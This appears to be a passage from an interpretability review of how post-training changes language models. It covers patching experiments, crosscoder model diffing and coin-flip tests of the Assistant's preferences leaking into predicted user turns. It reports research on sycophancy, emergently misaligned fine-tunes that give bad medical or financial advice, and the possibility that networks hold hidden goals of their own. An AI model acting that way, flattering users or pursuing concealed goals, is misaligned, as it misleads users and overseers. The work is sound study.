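A component's activation can matter even if training never changed the component. Suppose fine-tuning changes a neuron in layer 3, and an unchanged head in layer 14 passes on the neuron's signal. Patching the head's output into the base model transfers the behaviour, but copying the head's weights would do nothing. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore copied the weights of single heads and neurons from instruction-tuned Llama models into their base versions.

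They studied six instructions about form, such as writing in capital letters or avoiding commas. For each one, they computed a direction, which is the average difference between the tuned model's activations with and without the instruction. They then measured how much closer a patch brought the base model's activations to this direction, as a share of the gap between the two models.

For the capital-letters instruction in Llama-3.2-3B, activation patching identified mainly heads in the middle layers, while weight patching identified neurons in the early layers. Removing a few of the heads badly damaged the tuned model's performance. Restoring them in the base model helped little, but restoring the early neurons helped much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons create a signal for the instruction, the middle heads collect and direct it, and later neurons turn it into text.

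They also traced the inputs of the 20 most important heads back to earlier neurons. On average, weight patching had also identified about 35% of the neurons they found. This gives some support for the proposed path, but both rankings use how much training changed each neuron, so some overlap is expected.

Patching weights one component at a time can miss changes that work only together. Removing a small group of early neurons could suddenly destroy the behaviour even though no single neuron accounted for it. The four-way comparison has the same problem at a larger scale. The method also depends on having a good direction for the instruction. Sun and colleagues chose these six tasks because the directions for the benchmark's other tasks were too weak, so the results may not apply to behaviours as diffuse as a personality.

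### Where a trait is readable and where it matters

An exploratory experiment posted online in 2026 studied personality traits directly, extending work on function vectors, which are activations that carry a task from a prompt with worked examples into one without them. Probes for sycophancy, agreeableness and risk-seeking in a chat model worked best at layers 20 and 21. The components that mattered most for sycophancy were about six layers earlier, mainly attention in the middle of the network. Switching off twelve small components, including nine attention heads in layers 10 to 16, lowered sycophantic choices from 97% to 78%, while accuracy on science questions fell only from 98% to 95%.

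The author guesses that instruction tuning builds the Assistant persona on top of mechanisms from the base model, so a probe at a late layer detects the result of those mechanisms. The experiment did not test this, because it did not compare the traits in a base model. A simpler possible explanation for the gap is that a trait may remain readable after the network has finished using it, as with Gilg and colleagues' preference probe. This could happen whichever stage of training created the trait.

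The same author tried to repair a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that had learned to give bad medical advice. Copying the outputs of 17 heads from the original model raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 27 out of 36, close to the original's 30. Installing the bad behaviour in the original was harder. Adding the average difference between the two models eliminated its preference for safe answers on multiple-choice questions, which fell from 25.1 logits to −0.2. But when it wrote its own replies, 9 of 15 were still safe, compared with 12 after a random change of the same size. A patch that reverses a choice between two letters may therefore install very little of the character that would normally make that choice.

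### Features found only in the post-trained model

All these methods start with a behaviour and look for its cause. With model diffing, researchers can instead search for differences between the two models without choosing a behaviour first. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced crosscoders for this purpose. A crosscoder learns one set of features from the activations of both models. Each feature has a separate output vector for each model. If the base model's vector is close to zero, the feature appears to belong only to the post-trained model.

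Such a feature may not be new, because the penalty or limit that crosscoders use to keep most features inactive can make a feature shared by both models look specific to one. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. According to Laubrock, their comparison suggests that much of what chat training adds is concentrated at the tokens of the chat template.

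Crosscoders can also miss real differences. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested several methods on ten models, each fine-tuned to have a particular behaviour, such as emergent misalignment. A method succeeded if it found a relevant feature and steering with that feature changed the behaviour. Two standard crosscoders succeeded on five and four models, and another existing method succeeded on six. The paper's new crosscoder, which reserves some features for differences between the two models being compared, succeeded on all ten. So when an ordinary crosscoder finds no feature specific to a fine-tuned model, as happened with the bad medical advice, that is weak evidence that training added nothing new.

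The method no longer requires the two models to have a common origin. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B by matching their activations on 100 million tokens. Because both models had been post-trained, a feature specific to one could come from its pre-training, post-training or design.

The concentration at template tokens agrees with what Loos and Eberle found by exchanging keys and values. We should partly expect it, since training puts little pressure on a base model to develop features for markers that rarely appear in its data. Laubrock used plain prompts without those markers, and by the middle of the network the effect of post-training was again mostly at the tokens between the text and the answer. The important positions may therefore be wherever the prompt cues a response, whether with a special marker or the word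 "Answer".

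## Coin flips and random numbers before and after post-training

A chat model normally writes only the Assistant's turns, but it can also predict the user's turns. Marks and colleagues looked for the Assistant's preferences there. In their test, the user tosses a coin to decide what to ask for, and the network predicts how it landed. Nobody in the conversation controls the coin, so a network that only predicts text should give heads and tails about even odds.

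### A coin toss in the user's turn

In one version, the user will ask for the chance of rolling a total of 7 with two dice if the coin lands heads, or for a program to work out how much poison in a city's water supply would do the most harm if it lands tails. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the dice question was among Claude Sonnet 4.5's most preferred tasks and the poisoning program was among its least preferred. The text stops just before the user reports the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

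This example shows little by itself. When Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) had GPT-4o toss a coin 200 times with nothing depending on the result, it answered "heads" 85% of the time (*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*). Claude might also say "heads" this often, whatever the tasks are.

Marks and colleagues paired each of five preferred tasks with each of five dispreferred ones and ran each pair twice, swapping which task went with heads, for 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 versions. In each version, they divided the probability of the preferred outcome by the combined probability of heads and tails. The post-trained model gave the preferred outcome a much higher probability than the other one, while the base model typically gave each about 50%.

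Swapping which outcome is heads cancels a bias toward heads. Suppose a model outputs "heads" with probability 0.85 whatever the tasks are. The preferred outcome gets 0.85 when it is heads and 0.15 when it is tails, which averages to 0.5.

A real effect of the task remains after averaging, though the bias toward heads can make it look smaller. A 0.85 probability of heads corresponds to a logit difference of about 1.73. Suppose the model also adds 1 to the logit of whichever side stands for the preferred task. The preferred outcome then leads by 2.73 when it is heads and trails by 0.73 when it is tails, which gives probabilities of 0.94 and 0.32, with an average of 0.63. Without the bias toward heads, the same preference would have produced 0.73.

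### The same test on open models

Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the test on models that anyone can download. Nguyen paired ten harmless tasks with ten harmful ones and varied both the side of the coin and the order of the tasks, making 400 versions. Varying the order separately guards against a bias toward whichever task the text describes first.

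The base models stayed close to even odds at every size, except for Qwen 2.5 72B, which deviated mildly. The table gives the results for six post-trained models, converted to the average probability of the harmless outcome.

| Post-trained model | Probability of the harmless outcome |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 79% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63% |
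| Gemma 3 27B | 79% |

Larger models generally showed a stronger effect. Gemma 3 4B was an odd case that slightly favoured the harmful outcome.

Nguyen also asked each model directly, in the Assistant's turn, which task in each pair it would prefer. The models chose the harmless task every time, so Nguyen compared the sizes of the logit differences. Pairs with a larger difference tended to produce a more lopsided coin. Across the six models, the correlation was 0.46 for individual pairs and 0.62 for averages over each harmful task.

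These results still don't quite show that the coin follows the Assistant's preferences in general. In every pair, the preferred task was harmless and the other was harmful, so the network might only be avoiding text that leads toward harm. Marks and colleagues found independent evidence of such avoidance when they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a list of instructions for making anthrax, with no conversation around it. The model always changed the subject. Testing a pair of harmless tasks, one that the Assistant likes and one that it finds dull, would distinguish the two explanations.

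Nguyen tested a checkpoint of OLMo 3.1 32B from each stage of training. The model's coin flips stayed nearly fair after supervised fine-tuning and became lopsided during preference training. A related model, OLMo 3 32B Think, went through the same kinds of stages but didn't develop the effect. Its preference data compared a strong model's reasoning with a weak model's, while the data for OLMo 3.1 32B compared chat replies. The effect may therefore depend on training the network to prefer some assistant behaviors over others.

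Nguyen gives two good reasons to doubt that post-training simply taught the networks that users rarely ask for harmful things. First, safety training includes many harmful requests, so a network that learned about users from it should predict more of them. Second, the effect changed when other researchers fine-tuned the models on data in which users made ordinary requests and the Assistant gave harmful advice. Training on bad financial advice lowered the probability of the harmless outcome from 54% to about 41% in Llama 3.1 8B, and similar training lowered it from 81% to 55% in Qwen 2.5 14B.

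### Choosing a number at random

Number choice provides a useful comparison because no task depends on the answer. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked models for a random integer from 1 to N and calculated the exact probability of each answer instead of collecting samples:

P(n) = sum over spellings of n of [P(spelling) × P(stopping after it)]

The spellings are the number with and without a space in front. Without the second factor, the probability of writing 1 would include any cases in which the model writes the token "1" as the start of 17.

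Ansari rescaled the probabilities of the valid answers to add up to 1, then measured the distance from a uniform choice as half the sum of |P(n) − 1/N|, where N is the number of valid answers. The distance is 0 if every number is equally likely. If a model always gives the same number from 1 to 30, that number's probability is 29/30 too high and the other 29 probabilities are each 1/30 too low, so the distance is 29/30, or about 0.967.

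In all 15 pairs of base and tuned models where both gave usable answers, the tuned model's answers were less uniform. For the range 1 to 30, the distance from a uniform distribution rose from 0.135 to 0.966 in Gemma 3 4B, whose tuned version answered 17 almost every time. The smallest rise, from 0.145 to 0.260, was in SmolLM2-1.7B. Sampling settings explain little of this, since a common one that discards the least likely tokens typically changed the distance by only 0.035.

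The next table shows which numbers lost probability. Each figure is the median across models, and a value of 1 means that a group of numbers has the same probability as it would in a uniform choice.

| Numbers | Base, 1–30 | Tuned, 1–30 | Base, 1–100 | Tuned, 1–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and last | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Multiples of 10 | 1.12 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Other multiples of 5 | 1.33 | 0.59 | 1.10 | 0.16 |

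The last two rows leave out the first and last numbers of the range. Base models already chose these endpoints less often than other numbers, and post-trained models almost never chose them. Base models did not avoid round numbers, so that pattern began with post-training.

The finding about round numbers is firmer than the one about endpoints. Base models need examples to follow, and Ansari's prompt gave them two, with the answers 4 (from 1 to 7) and 9 (from 1 to 12). Neither answer is an endpoint, so the base models may have learned some of their avoidance of endpoints from the prompt. The answers aren't round numbers either, but that would, if anything, have discouraged round answers. The tuned models saw a chat prompt without examples. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters.

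Post-training changed the most likely number in 12 of the 15 pairs, so it did not simply exaggerate the base model's favourite. For example, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B most often chose 17, with a probability of 0.178, while the tuned version chose 15 with a probability of 0.993. Post-training also did not give the models a common favourite. The probability of 17 rose in ten pairs and fell in five.

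Jang and colleagues found a similar loss of randomness when they asked models to sample from a given distribution, such as a fair coin or a 70/30 split. In OLMo-2, the average distance from the requested distribution grew with every training stage after the base model, from 0.236 to 0.321, 0.411 and 0.442. Further training on text without instructions did not have this effect. In the Qwen2.5 family, the distance was 0.203 for the base model, 0.168 for a version trained extensively on more code, and 0.540 for the instruction-tuned version.

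The models still contained the relevant information. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write out the probabilities instead of drawing from them, its average distance from the target fell from 0.52 to 0.03.

### Habits that need no preference

A model asked for a random number can answer 17 almost every time. This may be because post-training rewards the network for finding one good reply and gives it little reason to keep equally good replies equally probable. Most of the probability then ends up on one number, and minor features of the network could determine which. A character's preference for 17 is a less likely cause, because nothing good or bad follows from the number and assistants with similar manners settle on different ones.

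Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, found that a single neuron can strongly influence which number Qwen3-4B chooses. They searched the last quarter of the model for neurons that affect this choice and selected one in layer 29. They then asked for a number from 1 to 40 in wordings they hadn't used in the search. Setting the neuron to zero raised the share of replies that were 17 from 2% to 77%. None of 100 random neurons with similar output weights had a comparable effect. Researchers can evidently control the choice through this neuron, but Huang and Liu say that the origin of the model's natural preferences and the full circuit behind them remain unknown.

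In another experiment, increasing the neuron's activation just before the answer began changed 17 to 15. The first digit was 1 either way, and the intervention stopped before the network processed that digit. It affected the second digit partly through information stored at the earlier token, which attention heads read later. A small intervention can therefore affect a choice without changing the token that comes before it.

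A persona could still contribute to these habits. A character who wants to seem random might avoid 1, 30 and round numbers because they look too deliberate. People show a similar pattern. In studies that Ansari cites, 28.4% of 1,770 people asked for a digit chose 7, and two psychologists suggested that 7 looks spontaneous because it is odd and is not an endpoint or a midpoint. Tuned models also avoid endpoints, but they don't avoid midpoints, and the psychologists' explanation doesn't cover round numbers. Ansari suggests that the training data may contain human habits, but the data isn't public. Researchers could easily test the role of personas by asking for the number under several of them. If the favourite changed, the choice would depend on the persona, even though no character had any stake in it.

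Such a habit can't explain the coin result. The tuned network is more likely to answer "heads" when heads leads to the harmless task, and "tails" when tails does, so something in it must connect each side with its task and distinguish between the tasks. The two effects may also arise at different stages of training. In OLMo-2, random choice was already worse after supervised fine-tuning, whereas coin flips in OLMo 3.1 became biased only with preference training. This comparison is only suggestive, because the models and measures differ.

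### Who or what favours the harmless task

Marks and colleagues sort the possible explanations by how much agency each one places outside the characters. They use "agency" to mean, roughly, having preferences about the future, reasoning about consequences and acting to bring about the preferred ones.

The shoggoth view, named after a fictional monster, is at one extreme. On this view, the network has goals of its own and plays the Assistant much as an actor plays Hamlet, though its psychology may be nothing like a person's. The coin result fits this view because the bias appears when the Assistant isn't speaking and would spare the network a task it disfavours. But this explanation also requires that post-training gave the network preferences that mirror the Assistant's, which makes the view hard to test. Outside conversations, post-trained models usually write much like base models and show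 no consistent goals, which Marks and colleagues count as evidence against strong versions of the view.

The narrative view is that the network has learned to continue a story in which events go the way the Assistant would like. Its main advantage is that it can explain why a coin, whose toss is an event and not a trait of the speaker, would tend to land on the side the Assistant wants. If the network had only made the user as kind and honest as the Assistant, the user would still report the unwanted side half the time. However, nobody has shown that tuned models predict the same good luck in other events, such as the weather or a lottery.

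The operating-system view is the opposite extreme from the shoggoth. It holds that the network is a neutral simulator and that any goals belong to the characters inside the simulation. The coin result is evidence against a strict version of this view, in which a post-trained model still only predicts text. A looser version allows for persona leakage, where post-training makes the Assistant's traits more likely in everything the network writes, or in every character it plays.

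Leakage is plausible because the same weights produce both speakers' words. Standard post-training adjusts those weights to improve only the Assistant's words and does nothing to keep new tendencies out of the user's. Researchers have seen other signs of leakage. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied why models that play users are more cooperative than real people. They had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on the same conversations first as the user and then as the assistant, and took the average difference in activations as a direction for the user's role. This direction pointed away, though not strongly, from most of the 20 assistant-like traits they compared it with, such as being cooperative. Steering the model along it at layers 11 to 13 made the model's requests shorter and more casual.

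The essay *what would it mean if assistants are privileged* describes informal tests with similar results. When Qwen 3 32B continued a user's message about building a bomb, it recast the plan as theoretical curiosity and switched to the style of its own written reasoning. Gemma 4 31B often failed to continue the user's turn and instead repeated one word or began answering as the Assistant.

The objection about the honest user also applies to leakage, so anything that leaks would have to be simpler than a whole character. The same essay quotes an Anthropic study in which a user reports taking a painkiller. While still reading the message, the post-trained model represented an overdose as "unsafe" and "dangerous", and the base model did not. Perhaps the network assesses the poisoning program in the same way to prepare the Assistant's reply, and this assessment also lowers the probability it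 gives to the side of the coin that leads to the program.

The router view, an intermediate position, holds that post-training may add a simple mechanism that selects which character to play, and that its selections may serve a goal none of the characters has. For example, a model trained to keep people talking might try one character after another until the user responds. Marks and colleagues don't apply this view to the coin toss, but it could explain the result. A router trained to keep conversations harmless might respond to the poisoning program by selecting a user who has second thoughts and misreports the toss. But such a simple mechanism should work poorly on text unlike its training data, and post-training rarely has the network write the user's turn.

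Leakage seems to me the simplest explanation, since changing only the Assistant's behaviour was enough to change the outcome of the coin flip. This evidence isn't decisive, because mirrored goals, or a story told in the Assistant's favour, would also change with the Assistant. Nguyen also concludes that the results don't show whether the Assistant's character has spread to the user's turn or post-training has given the predictor itself preferences.

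### How far anyone has traced the effect

No published study appears to have localised the coin effect by changing activations, so we don't know which heads, neurons or token positions cause it. Nguyen comes closest, by applying a logit lens at the last token of the prompt. The preference for the harmless side appeared from about the middle layer in Llama 3.1 8B and mostly in the last quarter of the layers in the Qwen models. After Llama was fine-tuned on dangerous advice about extreme sports, the curve of its preference across layers was nearly a mirror image of the original, so the same late layers may produce the opposite preference.

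In OLMo 3.1, Nguyen measured the probability of the harmless outcome minus that of the harmful one. In the base model, this difference reached 0.31 at around 90% of the network's depth, then fell to 0.10 at the output. Supervised fine-tuning mostly removed the late peak. Preference training brought it back at about 0.60, and the difference at the output was 0.40. The base model may therefore already favour the harmless outcome internally before its last layers cancel most of the difference. Like any logit-lens result, this still needs a causal test.

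Finding the effect in late layers doesn't connect it to a persona. *Benford's Curse* (2025) used the logit lens to study models' bias toward certain digits and found that this bias also arises mainly in the final layers.

### What probes and patches should find

The predictions in this table are inferences from the definitions of the four views, not results. They assume that researchers can find reliable directions for the user's character and the Assistant's traits.

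| Reading | What a probe should find in the user's turn | What should change the coin |
|---|---|---|
| The network's own goals | A preference between the tasks that stays the same whoever the user is | Removing that preference, but not changing the user's character |
| Router | A switch to a particular kind of user, probably a dishonest one, before the result | Patching in the user's character from a prompt with two harmless tasks |
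| Narrative | An expectation that events will turn out well, including in stories without an assistant | Changing that expectation, but not changing the user's character |
| Leakage | Traits or assessments of the Assistant where the user is speaking | Steering toward the user's role, or giving the user strong tastes of their own |

Finding where the network computes the effect would not show which of these readings is correct. If researchers patch the last token's activations from a version in which heads leads to the harmless task into one in which tails does, every reading predicts that the favoured side should switch from tails to heads when the patch is made at or after some layer. Patching between checkpoints could show whether the base model's late layers would also produce biased flips from the tuned model's activations, but each reading is compatible with either outcome.

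Some tests would also fail to distinguish leakage from goals that mirror the Assistant's. A probe may well detect the Assistant's dislike of the poisoning program at the words describing the program, simply because the network is preparing a reply. Steering those words with the preference vector from the task-choice experiments would probably shift the coin flip's result under either explanation.

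Changing the user's character would be more informative. Suppose the prompt described a user who hopes for the harmful task. If leakage causes the bias, the bias should weaken or even reverse, because the network would have clear evidence of what this user wants. If the cause is the network's own goals or a favourable narrative, the bias should remain. To tell those two apart, the prompt could say that the user will request the harmless task whatever the coin shows. A network pursuing a goal would then have no reason to favour either side. The narrative view is too loosely defined to give a firm prediction here, and the bias might persist if leakage works through a simple association between harm and one side of the coin.

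In Gemma 3 27B, the user's coin flips are clearly lopsided, yet Gilg and colleagues found no sign that the Assistant's preferences persisted when they assigned the same model other characters. Those characters had definite tastes, whereas the user flipping the coin has none that the model can infer. The Assistant's preferences may therefore affect another speaker mainly when the text gives little indication of what that speaker wants.
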